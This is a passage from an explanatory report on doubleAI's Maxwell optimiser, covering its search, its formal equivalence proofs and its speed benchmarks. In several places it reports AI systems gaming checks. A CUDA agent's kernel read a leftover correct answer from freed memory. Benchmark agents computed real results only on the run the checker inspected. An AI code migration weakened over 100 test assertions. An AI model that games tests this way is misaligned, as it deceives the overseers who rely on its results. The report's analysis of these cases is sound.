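where s is the current code with its measurements and critique, u is the best result so far, G is the best result still to come, and E means the average over possible outcomes. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) had developed this approach, in which only the highest reward counts, in *To the Max*.

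For example, a system might choose between a safe change that is certain to give a 2× speedup and a risky one that has a 10% chance of giving 5× and otherwise fails. If the best version so far is the original, the safe change is worth 2 and the risky one is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If the system has already found a 3× version, the safe change leaves the value at 3, while the risky one is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, so the risky change is the better choice.

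Ou and colleagues added MaxCode to several existing search methods. The strongest, CUDA-LLM, generates a group of candidates, continues with the fastest correct one, and repairs the candidates if none is correct. On single GPU operations from KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, MaxCode raised its median speed-up from 2.49× to 3.17×. The median rose from 1.45× to 1.61× on short sequences of operations, and from 1.42× to 1.74× on C++ programs from programming competitions. Taking the best of 64 attempts gave medians of 1.00×, 1.02× and 1.32× on the same three sets. Feedback between attempts seems to matter a lot, particularly for GPU code.

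Running every candidate takes time, so the researchers trained a second model to predict how fast the code from a line of attempts would eventually become. It can distinguish between two pieces of code that both score zero, such as one that does nothing and one that is nearly right but has a typing error. The system can then generate more candidates than it has time to run and test only the promising ones.

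A company could combine ArgMaxRL and MaxCode by training a model to produce more of the rare, very fast versions and then using that model in a search that tracks the best result. doubleAI's "experience" resembles the critiques in MaxCode, since both carry lessons from one attempt to the next.

### When Maxwell does its searching

doubleAI reports that the search for its GPU benchmark took a day and covered 235 problems. The system spent about six minutes on each problem if it worked on them one after another, or up to a day on each if it worked on them all at once. In the NetworkX demonstration, the faster code was in use within about 16 seconds.

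A full search in 16 seconds is unlikely. A language model that writes 200 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would produce about 3,200 in that time, perhaps a few hundred lines of code. That is enough for a first attempt at a small routine, but the system also has to gather data, compile the code and prove it correct. Many agents could write first attempts in parallel, but they would have little time to learn from the results.

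A smaller search is more plausible. Maxwell could start from a general design already known to be fast and adjust only a few settings, such as the number of threads, to suit the machine and the data. If it had also proved the general design correct for every permitted setting, it wouldn't need a new proof each time.

Maxwell might instead have stored the results of an earlier run. The Whisper recording is labelled "from a cold start", which could mean that no stored optimisations were available. In computing, however, the phrase often means only that a program has to load everything afresh, and it could still load faster versions saved on disk.

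It is also possible that doubleAI had done the work in advance for popular libraries and models. The company rewrote the kernels of pandas in July, three months before the launch, and its work on cuGraph had already included betweenness centrality, the calculation in the NetworkX demonstration. The cuGraph work was for GPUs and the demonstration used a CPU, so doubleAI would have needed different machine code. But it could have reused much of what it had learned about the algorithm.

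doubleAI's public statements point in different directions. Globes reported that the activity of the software and hardware, together with the data, generates Maxwell's instructions, which suggests that Maxwell writes new code during the run. The November work on serving a language model, which doubleAI did on four GPUs before measuring the finished engine, points instead to a separate search stage, at least for large jobs.

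Maxwell still seems most likely to search for faster code at length in advance, then quickly choose or adjust a version during the run. doubleAI could test this publicly with a program that someone outside the company had written that morning, on a computer with no saved results. If the program became several times faster within a minute, advance work on that particular program could not explain it. Repeating the test without an internet connection would show whether Maxwell needs doubleAI's servers to find the faster code.

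## How a faster version is proved equivalent to the original

doubleAI says that Maxwell uses proofs to establish that a new version of a program gives the same results as the old one. Most software companies rely on tests for this, but proofs also cover the inputs that nobody thought to test.

### What tests miss

Anthropic saw how much tests can miss when it moved its Messages API, the service that connects customers' programs to its Claude models, from Python to Rust. Like Maxwell, the migration aimed to keep the same behaviour while using far less processor time. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week, but that checking it was harder. That version passed about 98% of the tests, yet its output matched the old version's on only about a quarter of the production inputs that Anthropic compared.

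Both figures can be right, because a test usually checks one behaviour and a real request can depend on dozens. If a request depended on 70 separate behaviours and the new code got each right 98% of the time, all 70 would be right in only 24% of requests (0.98^70). Customers also come to rely on quirks that no test covers.

An audit also found more than 100 weakened assertions. An assertion is the line of a test that states what the result must be. For example, an assertion that requires a particular error message might be weakened to accept any error, so faulty code can pass.

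Anthropic treated the old API as the standard of correctness, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the two versions. Maxwell could do something similar by running both versions of a routine on live data for a while. However, this would take more computing power than running the original alone, and it would compare the versions only on the data that arrived.

Tests are even less reliable when a system searches for high scores. The AI CUDA Engineer, whose announced speed-ups Sakana AI had to revise in 2025, had exploited the way the checking program handled memory. In a simple exploit of this kind, the checking program runs the standard kernel, records its answer and frees the memory that held it. The new kernel then requests memory for its own results and receives the same block, which still contains the right answer. The kernel passes the test without calculating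 anything, so it appears to be extremely fast.

Benchmark designers have since made such cheating harder. Later in 2025 Sakana AI released robust-kbench, which tests each kernel under more varied conditions. SOL-ExecBench, the Nvidia benchmark used in doubleAI's one-day search, runs candidates in separate processes, clears the chip's cache between runs and scans the code for known tricks. But these measures mainly stop known cheats, and honest mistakes can still get through. KernelBench's fixed tests accept some faulty kernels and reject some correct ones. Coding agents have written formally verified versions of all 100 of its single-operation tasks, so proofs are already practical for simple kernels.

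### Proof by solver

A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. To compare two routines, a verifier uses the solver to search for an input on which they differ. If the solver finds such a counterexample, the verifier rejects the new version. If the solver shows that none exists, the routines are equivalent. The usual tools are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Microsoft's Z3.

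Compilers often replace a multiplication by 2 with a left shift, which moves every bit of a number one place to the left. Adding a zero to a decimal number multiplies it by ten in the same way. For a 32-bit integer x, the verifier would ask for an x such that

x · 2 ≠ x << 1

where << means "shift left". The solver treats x as 32 unknown bits. In both expressions, the lowest bit of the result is 0, every other bit is a copy of its right-hand neighbour in x, and the highest bit of x drops out. The results agree whatever the bits are, so no such x exists.

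A computer could also try all 4.3 billion values of x within seconds. But a routine with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion a second. A solver avoids this by ruling out large groups of inputs in one step.

Replacing division by two with a right shift changes the result for negative odd numbers. In C and on most processors, signed integer division rounds towards zero, so −1/2 gives 0. A right shift rounds down, so shifting −1 gives −1. The solver would report −1, or another negative odd number, as a counterexample. Tests that used only a shop's stock levels would probably miss the error, because stock levels are rarely negative.

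### Proofs that depend on a guard

The right shift is still correct whenever x isn't negative. The verifier can add this condition to its question and ask for an x such that

x ≥ 0 and x / 2 ≠ x >> 1

No such x exists, so the verifier has proved that if the guard x ≥ 0 holds, the results are equal. In general, for an original routine f, a faster version g and a guard G, it has to prove that

G(x) implies f(x) = g(x), for every x

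The program runs g when the guard holds and f when it fails, so the result is the same as f's for every input, even though g alone doesn't guarantee this. This works only if the installed guard tests exactly the condition in the proof, and if nothing can change x between the check and the calculation.

A narrower guard usually makes the proof easier but lets the fast version run less often. If a guard never held, the verifier could prove any replacement correct because there would be no inputs to cover, but the replacement would never run. Maxwell therefore has to measure how often a guard holds, as well as prove that the two versions are equivalent when it does.

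Sometimes a slightly slower version needs no guard. Adding 1 to negative numbers before the right shift gives the same result as x/2 for every x, and compilers commonly use this form. It takes an extra instruction or two, so the guarded version is faster only if the guard takes less time than those instructions, for example because one check covers a whole list.

In 2013, Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken of Stanford University presented STOKE, which combined search and proof in this way. It made random changes to machine code, threw out candidates that failed tests, and used a solver to prove the rest equivalent to the original. STOKE could handle only code without loops. *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (2015), by the same researchers and Berkeley Churchill, extended the approach to loops and to versions that are correct only under certain conditions. The results were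 often several times faster than code from ordinary compilers. Maxwell's use of conditional proofs is therefore well founded, though the Stanford work dealt with small routines and did not replace them in live programs.

Proofs of this kind also catch experts' mistakes. In 2021 Nuno Lopes and colleagues used a solver-based tool, Alive2, to check the optimisations in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and found 47 new bugs.

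### Loops, memory and parallel threads

No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Suppose one routine returns 0, and another runs a program P and then returns 0. They are equivalent only if P eventually stops. A method that could decide equivalence for every pair could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

A verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Maxwell can treat running out of time as a rejection and keep the original code, which is safe but loses some speed. Its task is also easier than comparing two arbitrary programs, because it chooses the new version and can select one that is easy to prove equivalent to the original.

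Loops are difficult because the number of repetitions isn't known in advance. Suppose the original adds up a list of integers one by one, keeping a running total s. The faster version handles two at a time and keeps separate totals, a for the odd positions and b for the even ones. The verifier can't check every possible length, but it can prove that a + b = s before the loop starts and that each further pair of numbers keeps this true. The totals then match for lists of any even length, and an odd one needs only a final addition. Someone has to find the equation a + b = s, and finding its equivalent for a complicated loop is much harder. A language model can suggest candidates, and a wrong one is harmless because the proof fails. Some tools, including Alive2, check only a limited number of repetitions, which leaves longer loops unproved.

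A faster version can give different results from the original when two names refer to the same data. Suppose a routine divides every number in a list by the first number and writes the results to another list. A faster version might read the first number only once. For the list 2, 4, 6, both versions give 1, 2, 3. But if the caller asks for the results in the same list, the original overwrites the 2 with 1 and then divides the other numbers by 1, giving 1, 4, 6. The faster version still gives 1, 2, 3, so it isn't equivalent, even though its result is probably what the programmer wanted. A guard that compares the addresses of the two lists would solve the problem.

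Parallel code is harder to verify because the steps of its threads can run in many different orders. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.5 trillion. A GPU runs thousands of threads. If the order affects the result, the original may give different answers from one run to the next, so "the same result" has no clear meaning. The verifier can then prove only that any result the new version gives is one the original could have given.

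doubleAI may have faced this problem in its work on cuGraph. SGNL Intelligence's *The Machine That Writes the Machine*, an automatically compiled digest, described one of WarpSpeed's fastest kernels as deliberately allowing harmless data races. In a data race, threads use the same piece of memory without coordinating, and at least one of them writes to it. If the digest is right, someone had to establish that those races really were harmless in every possible order, and tests are poor at this because a rare order may never occur during testing.

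### When two numbers count as equal

Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common "double precision" format keeps about 16. Near 10^16 it can represent only every second whole number, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. The order of the steps therefore matters:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

In ordinary mathematics both are 1. This difference affects many of the most useful optimisations. The loop with two totals gives exactly the same answer as the original for integers but may not for floating-point numbers, and the same is true when 16 processor cores each add up part of a list. Processors also have an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. It is faster and usually more accurate, but it can change the last digit.

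A company that promises equivalence therefore has to define it. The strictest definition, identical bits, is easy to understand but rules out most reordering. A looser definition requires the results to be close, for example within one part in a million. It allows much faster code, particularly on GPUs, but has several weaknesses.

A system that keeps improving its own code must compare each new version with the original, not with the previous replacement, because small differences can add up. Suppose the original gives 1.000, the first replacement gives 1.009 and the next gives 1.018. Each replacement is within 0.01 of the version before it, but the second is 0.018 away from the original.

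A small difference can also have a large effect if the program uses the number to make a decision, such as which depot to choose in the earlier delivery example or whether a payment is over a limit. Finally, a loose tolerance can hide real errors. If all the correct results are around 0.001 and the test allows a difference of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

A verifier could also prove that two versions would agree with exact arithmetic, and then separately calculate how much rounding can make their results differ. This allows arithmetic operations to be reordered and still gives a bound for every permitted input, but the bound can be too wide to be useful after a long calculation.

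### Proofs about machine code

A proof about source code would not be enough for Maxwell, because the compiler could still introduce an error when producing machine code. Several groups showed in autumn 2026 that proofs about machine code are practical even for large programs.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a computer-checked proof that covers a Linux process running a complete 64-bit PC program. The security firms Zellic and V12 believe it is the first such proof to be published. Because the proof is about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, and the same method covers programs in any language. Such work has also grown quickly in scale. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, all at the level of machine code, in a project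 by Anthropic and the company Theorem. The proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. People can't read that much, but Lean's own checker confirmed the proofs. People had to trust only that checker and about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what the agents had to prove. The agents had to prove the statement as approved. Otherwise, an agent could have made its task easier by changing the statement, much as someone can make faulty code pass a test by weakening an assertion.

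Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argued that the main difficulty is now writing the statement to be proved. A checked proof applies only to a particular model of the software and a specification, which is a precise description of what the software should do. If either is wrong, the program can be faulty even when the proof is correct.

Maxwell avoids much of this difficulty because the original code serves as the specification. Nobody has to describe what a pandas routine should do, since the new version only has to do what the old one does, including its bugs. But doubleAI still needs an accurate model of the processor, and it has to decide what counts as a result. For example, if the original stops with an error after writing half of its output, an equivalent version may have to leave the same half written.

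The processor model is probably a bigger problem on GPUs. Nvidia doesn't publish a full specification of its chips' machine code, but it does document PTX, the language its software translates into machine code. If doubleAI proves its kernels correct in PTX, customers also have to trust Nvidia's translator, as most GPU users already do. doubleAI hasn't disclosed the level at which its GPU proofs work.

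### What doubleAI says about its verifier

Maxwell's verifier is separate from the language model and, according to Globes, accepts only the segments of generated code that it can prove correct. This design is sound because the model's mistakes only waste time, as long as the verifier rejects them. The model could also write the proofs itself, as DeepMind's agents did, because a simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

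Globes also reported that doubleAI uses the verifier for proofs in mathematics and computer science. This suggests that the verifier is a general proof checker similar to Lean, perhaps with solvers for the routine parts, and not just a tool for comparing machine code. doubleAI hasn't named the software it uses or published the share of candidates that the verifier rejects or how long a typical proof takes. Proof time matters because Maxwell works while the program is running. A solver can check a formula with a few shifts and additions in milliseconds, but a formula with several 64-bit multiplications can take hours or never finish.

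Checking segments separately keeps each proof small. If every new segment gives exactly the same bits as the old one, the whole program must too. If the segments' outputs are only close, the program's final results may not be. A new segment might return 1.0000002 where the original returned 1.0000001, and the next segment might subtract 1, turning a difference of one part in ten million into a factor of two. doubleAI would then also have to prove how errors grow from one segment to the next.

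### Formal proof and PAC reasoning

Before Maxwell, doubleAI's founders had written about a weaker kind of guarantee. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, describes how an AI could solve long problems with a controlled risk of error. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory. "Approximately" means the answer may be wrong for a small fraction ε of cases, and "probably" means there is a small chance δ that it is wrong for more than that.

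The approach addresses how errors build up in long chains of reasoning. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps has no errors only 37% of the time. The paper proposes dividing problems into steps whose errors the system can control. If each of the 100 steps has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance of any error in the chain is at most 1%.

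Applied to testing code, the same idea gives a simple formula. If a new version is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is less than (1 − ε)^n. To keep this chance below δ, a tester needs about

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

tests, all of them passed. For an error rate of at most one in a thousand and a δ of 1%, about 4,600 tests are enough. For one in a million, the number rises to 4.6 million. That may sound very safe, but if a program calls the routine a million times a second, one wrong result in a million still means about one every second.

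The guarantee also holds only for inputs like those in the tests. If a customer's data later change, the error rate could be much higher. A formal proof has neither weakness, because it rules out errors on every permitted input, however rare.

Some probabilistic checks come much closer to a proof. Mirage, an optimiser for AI programs developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two versions by running both on random numbers in a special arithmetic that has no rounding. Suppose the two versions amount to different polynomials of degree 10, and the test picks each input from about two billion values. A theorem limits the chance that their results match anyway to about one in 200 million. A second test reduces it to about one in 46 quadrillion. This chance depends only on the tester's random numbers, so changes in the customer's data don't affect it. The method works only for certain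 kinds of calculation, and it doesn't cover rounding errors.

Public descriptions of doubleAI's earlier work blur the difference between proving code correct and testing it. SGNL Intelligence wrote that the PAC method behind WarpSpeed used SMT solvers and algorithmic verifiers to prove kernels correct, while doubleAI's own release in March described a search for difficult test inputs. Both accounts could be accurate, since solvers are also good at finding inputs on which a faulty version fails, but passing tests chosen with a solver's help doesn't prove a kernel correct. For Maxwell, doubleAI uses the stronger term "formally proven", which allows no error rate. If the company means this literally, it has changed its method considerably since March.

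### Which definition Maxwell uses

doubleAI hasn't disclosed whether "equivalent" means identical bits or results that are close enough. Its product page promises equivalence to the original code without defining it. Constantin reported the company's claim as a proof that each change leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, which sounds like the strict definition but could also ignore the last few digits.

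The launch demonstrations don't settle whether the faster code is equivalent to the original. doubleAI shows the two Whisper runs producing identical transcripts and the two NetworkX runs printing identical results. Whisper scores each possible next piece of text and normally picks the highest, so small changes in the scores rarely alter the transcript. The NetworkX comparison would be stronger evidence if the script printed every digit, because betweenness centrality adds up many fractions, and the rounding errors could differ between versions.

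Under the strict definition, Maxwell could still merge kernels, arrange data better in memory and skip unnecessary work. It would have to give up most reordering of sums and nearly all reductions in precision, which are among the main ways to speed up AI kernels. An average speed-up of more than four times would be impressive under that rule, so Maxwell seems more likely to allow small differences in AI kernels, and perhaps to require identical results for integers and text in data pipelines, but this is only a guess.

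Small numerical differences matter more to some customers than to others. A company that generates video would hardly notice a change in the seventh digit of a pixel's brightness, but a bank that compares its totals with another system's to the cent might have to investigate every mismatch. doubleAI could answer most of these questions by publishing one example from a GPU kernel, with the original code, the faster version, the guard and the exact statement that the verifier proved.

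## Results on GPU kernels and data libraries

Most of doubleAI's published speed results are for a graph library, a data library and a benchmark of AI kernels. The company wrote the faster code beforehand for the graph library and the benchmark, and probably did the same for the data library.

### The graph library cuGraph

A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as bank accounts joined by payments. cuGraph uses a GPU to perform standard calculations on graphs. The calculations Nvidia lists include PageRank, which ranks points by the links they receive from other important points, and Louvain, which finds groups of closely linked points. Another is betweenness centrality, which doubleAI used in its CPU demonstration.

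doubleAI compared its rewritten kernels with Nvidia's own, which engineers had tuned for about ten years. It used three data-centre chips, the A100, L4 and A10G, all older than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Every algorithm ran faster on every chip, by 3.6 times on average, and 55% of the kernels became more than twice as fast.

The other 45% must have gained less than that, so the speedups varied widely. doubleAI's press release doesn't specify the kind of average. If 3.6× is an ordinary average over the same kernels, the faster 55% averaged between 4.9× and 5.7×. If it is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very large values, they averaged between 5.8× and 10.3×.

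The press release also gives no figures for individual algorithms, so it doesn't show which gained most or least. The largest gains probably came from kernels that Nvidia had to keep general. A library kernel may have to handle weighted and unweighted links on several generations of chip, while a specialised one can assume a single case. A kernel that already reads memory as fast as the chip allows would have gained little.

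Checking graph results is harder than comparing two lists of numbers because a graph problem can have several right answers. For example, two routes between the same points may be equally short, and a faster kernel may return a different one from the original kernel. doubleAI therefore used its PAC testing method, which accepts any valid answer but doesn't prove that the kernels are equivalent.

The new library is public, so anyone with one of the three chips can repeat the measurements. cuGraph was a demanding target because it is already a fast replacement for slower software. According to Nvidia, NetworkX calculations can run 50 or even 500 times faster with cuGraph than on a CPU, depending on the algorithm and the size of the graph. A NetworkX user with a suitable GPU could therefore already get a much larger speedup from cuGraph, which is free, than the 3.5× in doubleAI's CPU demonstration.

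### pandas and the 38× figure

pandas holds tables in memory and filters, joins and summarises them. On 26 July 2026 doubleAI published "Blazing Fast pandas Without Changing a Line". Its product page summarises the work in one sentence: Maxwell rewrote the kernels of pandas from scratch and specialised them for modern hardware. That sentence describes a new version of a library, made in advance, and doesn't mention replacing code during a run. It leaves out which operations became faster, on what data, and how doubleAI checked the results.

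The pandas work is the most likely source of the launch figure of 38× for data pipelines, because pandas is the only data library among the research on the product page, but the page doesn't link the two. Constantin reported the figure as "more than 38 times" on real-world workloads, also without giving a dataset, a processor or a baseline. It could be an average over many pipelines or the best result from one.

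A speed-up of 38× over pandas is believable, because ordinary pandas leaves most of a modern processor idle. Daily Dose of Data Science's *Accelerate Pandas 20x using FireDucks* explains that pandas uses a single core and carries out each operation immediately, so it can't plan a sequence of operations as a whole. Suppose a program selects last year's sales and adds up their prices. pandas first builds a table of the selected sales, with all their columns, and then reads the prices from it. A faster method would be to go through the original table once and read only the dates and prices. Sharing that work perfectly among 56 cores would make it up to 56 times faster again. In practice the gain is smaller, because the cores share memory and some operations are hard to divide.

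FireDucks, another replacement for pandas, uses both of these opportunities. According to KDnuggets' *FireDucks*, it translates the program into an intermediate language designed for tables, optimises it, and runs the result on several cores. The 20× figure in the newsletter's title comes without test conditions, so it can't be used to compare FireDucks' speed with Maxwell's.

Unlike Maxwell, Nvidia's cudf.pandas doesn't rewrite code while it runs. Its fast routines are written beforehand, and it sends each operation to a GPU where it can and leaves the rest to pandas on the CPU. *cuDF pandas Accelerator Mode*, from Nvidia's open-source data science project RAPIDS, reports a speed-up of 150× on a 5-gigabyte benchmark, with a Grace Hopper GPU and an Intel Xeon Platinum 8480C CPU. For an 8-gigabyte dataset with a lot of text, Nvidia reports "up to 30x". doubleAI's 38× lies between these two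 figures.

These results can't be used to rank the three systems. cudf.pandas needs a GPU, which costs extra, and doubleAI hasn't said which kind of chip its 38× figure applies to. A useful comparison would run the same pipeline through all three on the same machine, starting with the data on disk, since none of them can make a slow disk much faster.

Other tools besides Maxwell leave the programmer's code alone. Nvidia's *Speed Up Existing pandas Pipelines Without a Rewrite* shows that a user can switch on cudf.pandas with one command-line option. This is useful because many other fast data libraries require changes to the program. Singh and colleagues point out that these libraries' commands differ from those of pandas and from each other, and that rewriting by hand leads to mistakes. Pandas can also handle only data that fits in memory, they note, and faster kernels alone wouldn't remove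 that limit.

### How SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models, for the B200, a data-centre chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", Nvidia's term for the fastest time the hardware allows. Of the problems, 94 contain a single operation, 82 contain a sequence of operations, 33 use low-precision numbers of eight or four bits, and 26 come from FlashInfer-Bench, an earlier benchmark of routines for serving language models. Most problems have about 16 versions with different input sizes, called "workloads".

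Nvidia finds the limit for a workload by calculating how long the chip needs to do the arithmetic and how long it needs to move the data. The chip can do both at once, so the limit is the longer of the two times. One workload in the benchmark multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It has to move 126 megabytes, which takes about 16 microseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes about 60 microseconds, so no kernel for this workload should finish sooner than that.

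The score is then

S = (Tb − Tsol) / ((Tk − Tsol) + (Tb − Tsol))

where Tk is the kernel's time, Tb the baseline's time and Tsol the limit. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and one that gives wrong results scores 0. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 10. A kernel that takes 50 microseconds scores 90/130 = 0.69. One that takes 20 scores 0.9, even though it still takes twice as long as the limit.

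Nvidia calculates the limit from the arrays' sizes, ignoring their values, and checks kernels on randomised inputs. The benchmark therefore tests how well a system fits code to a chip and to array sizes, but gives it little chance to exploit patterns in a customer's data, which is a large part of what doubleAI says Maxwell does.

### How strong the baselines are

doubleAI wrote in May that Nvidia's baselines "are not soft targets". There is something to this. Lin and colleagues had several AI agents work on each problem over a number of rounds, let later agents build on earlier solutions, and kept the fastest correct version. *KernelArc* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports a problem on which a single agent got stuck at a score of 0.44, below the baseline. A team of agents eventually reached 0.55.

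The agents that made the baselines could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, while competitors may write in low-level GPU languages. Beating a baseline is therefore a weaker result than beating the best kernel a specialist could write by hand. The baselines seem to leave the most room for improvement on low-precision numbers. According to *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a perfect kernel would be about 10 times faster than the baseline on single operations and on sequences, 29 times faster on FlashInfer-Bench, and 38 times faster on the low-precision set. This 38× hardware limit is unrelated to doubleAI's figure for data pipelines. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates the limits, also finds the most room in the low-precision set. Real chips may not quite reach these limits, because they slow down when they get too hot or use too much power.

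### Maxwell and its rivals on the benchmark

In April 2026, *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Wilson Lin, Modi and colleagues, reported the first major results, which came from Cursor's team of agents. doubleAI published results for Maxwell, then called WarpSpeed, in May and led in all four problem sets. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports that a newer system of the same name had taken first place in the FlashInfer-Bench set by 30 October.

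| System | Date | Problems | Faster than the baseline | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's agents | April 2026 | All 235 | 63% of problems | 1.38× |
| WarpSpeed, now Maxwell | May 2026 | All 235 | 90% of problems | 2.24× |
| ForgeKernel | October 2026 | 26 from FlashInfer-Bench | 98% of workloads | 5.54× |

doubleAI's lead over Cursor is large, and both teams worked on the same problems within about a month of each other. The search times are harder to compare. Cursor used 27 chips for three weeks, or 567 chip-days. doubleAI searched for one day, so it used less computing power only if it had fewer than 567 chips at work. It reportedly owns about 1,000, so the shorter time alone doesn't make its search more efficient.

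doubleAI gained most on low-precision kernels, where the baselines leave the most room. Its best was an attention kernel for four-bit numbers. Attention is the step in which a language model weighs the earlier parts of a text against each other. This kernel ran 14.9 times faster than the baseline and, according to doubleAI, essentially at the hardware limit. At the other end, about 23 of the 235 problems had no version that beat the baseline.

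ForgeKernel's 5.54× speedup is about two and a half times Maxwell's, but that doesn't show it is that much better. The figure covers only 26 problems, which have more room for improvement than most. Nvidia also keeps its baselines secret and may replace them with faster ones, so results from May and October may have been measured against different baselines. ForgeKernel's score of 0.815 was the highest of any public entry on those 26 problems. It also led three rankings for Huawei's Ascend chips, so its methods aren't limited to Nvidia's hardware.

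Other specialised agents compete with Maxwell. *FastKernels* (2026) compared five systems, not including Maxwell, on the kind of kernels companies use in production. An agent called KDA came first under all three scoring methods, while Claude Code came fourth and Codex fifth. The ranking supports doubleAI's view that general coding agents are weak at this work, but it also suggests that doubleAI isn't the only developer with a better system.

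### What counts as correct on SOL-ExecBench

The benchmark checks each kernel by running it on several sets of random inputs. The results must match a reference program's within a tolerance, though for some problems a small share of the numbers may fall outside it. Edward Lin and colleagues also allow a kernel to do 32-bit calculations in 16 bits if the results stay within tight tolerances. A verifier that required bit-for-bit identical results would reject such a kernel. The 2.24× figure therefore doesn't measure how fast Maxwell's kernels are when each must be proved equivalent.

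Cheating is a problem on this benchmark. When Nvidia ran its own agents on the problems, its checks flagged 14.5% of their submissions. One kernel calculated the right answer on its first run, which the checker inspected, and then did no work in the timed repetitions. Nvidia has since closed many such loopholes. doubleAI found cheats in some of Cursor's kernels and says they explain the widest of Cursor's few leads. It also acknowledges that both systems had optimised against the benchmark's checks.

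The timing also differs from normal use. Before each measurement, the benchmark clears the chip's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. In a real AI model, the previous kernel has often just left its results there, so the next one may run faster than it does in the benchmark. Cursor's team tried one of its kernels in SGLang, a program for serving language models. The kernel was 1.84 times as fast as a human-optimised version from the FlashInfer library, but it reduced the wait for the first word of an answer by only about 3%, because other kernels take up most of that time.

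### 4.25× or 4.5× for AI kernels

doubleAI's product page lists 4.25×, but Constantin reported "more than 4.5 times", so the two figures can't both describe the same measurement. doubleAI hasn't explained the difference. It may have tested two groups of kernels or changed one of the figures.

The difference between 4.25× and 4.5× matters less than the missing test conditions. Kernels that take 100 seconds in total would finish in 23.5 seconds at the lower figure and 22.2 at the higher. Both figures are about twice the 2.24× from SOL-ExecBench, so they must come from other kernels, a weaker baseline or a better version of Maxwell. As in the Whisper demonstration, the baseline may have been PyTorch without its own compiler. It is also unclear whether Maxwell replaced these kernels in a running program or doubleAI installed them beforehand, and this is equally unclear for the 38× result.

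## Results on video generation and language-model serving

Besides its work on kernels and libraries, doubleAI has published results for two complete AI services: a video generator and a server that runs a language model for many coding agents at once. Both ran on Nvidia's B200 chips.

### LTX's video generator

LTX builds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It released the video model LTX-2.5 in August 2026. Video models of this kind start with random noise and refine it step by step into a compressed version of the clip, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

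LTX offers resolutions up to 4K, which need far more computation than lower ones. Van Weelie (2026), in *LTX releases LTX-2.5*, reported that the model makes a ten-second 720p clip in 6.8 seconds on two GB200 chips. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame. If attention compares every part of a clip with every other part, nine times as many parts need 81 times as many comparisons.

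Maxwell cut the time LTX's pipeline took to make a 4K clip on two B200s from 250 seconds to 134, a speed-up of 1.87×. Constantin, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that LTX, the customer, had itself found that Maxwell doubled the model's speed, which broadly confirms the figure.

The starting point was also much stronger than a plain Python script. According to doubleAI, LTX had compiled the whole pipeline, split the work on each clip across the GPUs, and given the decoder an attention kernel handwritten by its experts. LTX had therefore already made the easy improvements that might explain part of the Whisper result.

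doubleAI's product page doesn't break the saving down by step, but the total sets a minimum. Maxwell removed 116 of the 250 seconds, so the steps it improved must have taken at least 116 seconds before, or 46% of the running time. If they took 200 seconds, they became about 2.4 times faster. That is a large gain over expert work, though well below the 4.25× that doubleAI gives for AI kernels.

The page shows the two finished clips playing together, so a viewer can look for visible faults, but this is a weak check on quality. A strict check is difficult because, even if both runs start from the same noise, a rounding difference in an early step can grow into different details later, and the two clips may look equally good. To test whether Maxwell kept every bit the same, doubleAI could subtract one clip from the other and publish the result in an afternoon. If the clips were identical, the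 resulting video would be completely black.

### How a language-model server works

A language model handles a request in two phases, first reading the prompt and then writing the answer, both in tokens. The server can process all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits the reading phase. In the writing phase, the model needs each token before it can produce the next. As *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains, memory speed limits this phase. The chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters and relatively little calculating with them.

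DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the Chinese open-weight model in doubleAI's test, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. At four bits each, those 16 billion take up 8 gigabytes. A B200 can fetch 8 terabytes a second from memory, so it can generate at most 1,000 tokens a second for one user. All 552 billion parameters take up 276 gigabytes, which is more than one B200 can hold. The server therefore has to split the model across several chips, which can fetch their shares at the same time.

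Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from each fetch. A small draft component guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. vLLM's developers (2026) explain that the server keeps only the guesses that the full model accepts, so the drafts shouldn't change how the model answers. Bad guesses waste some work.

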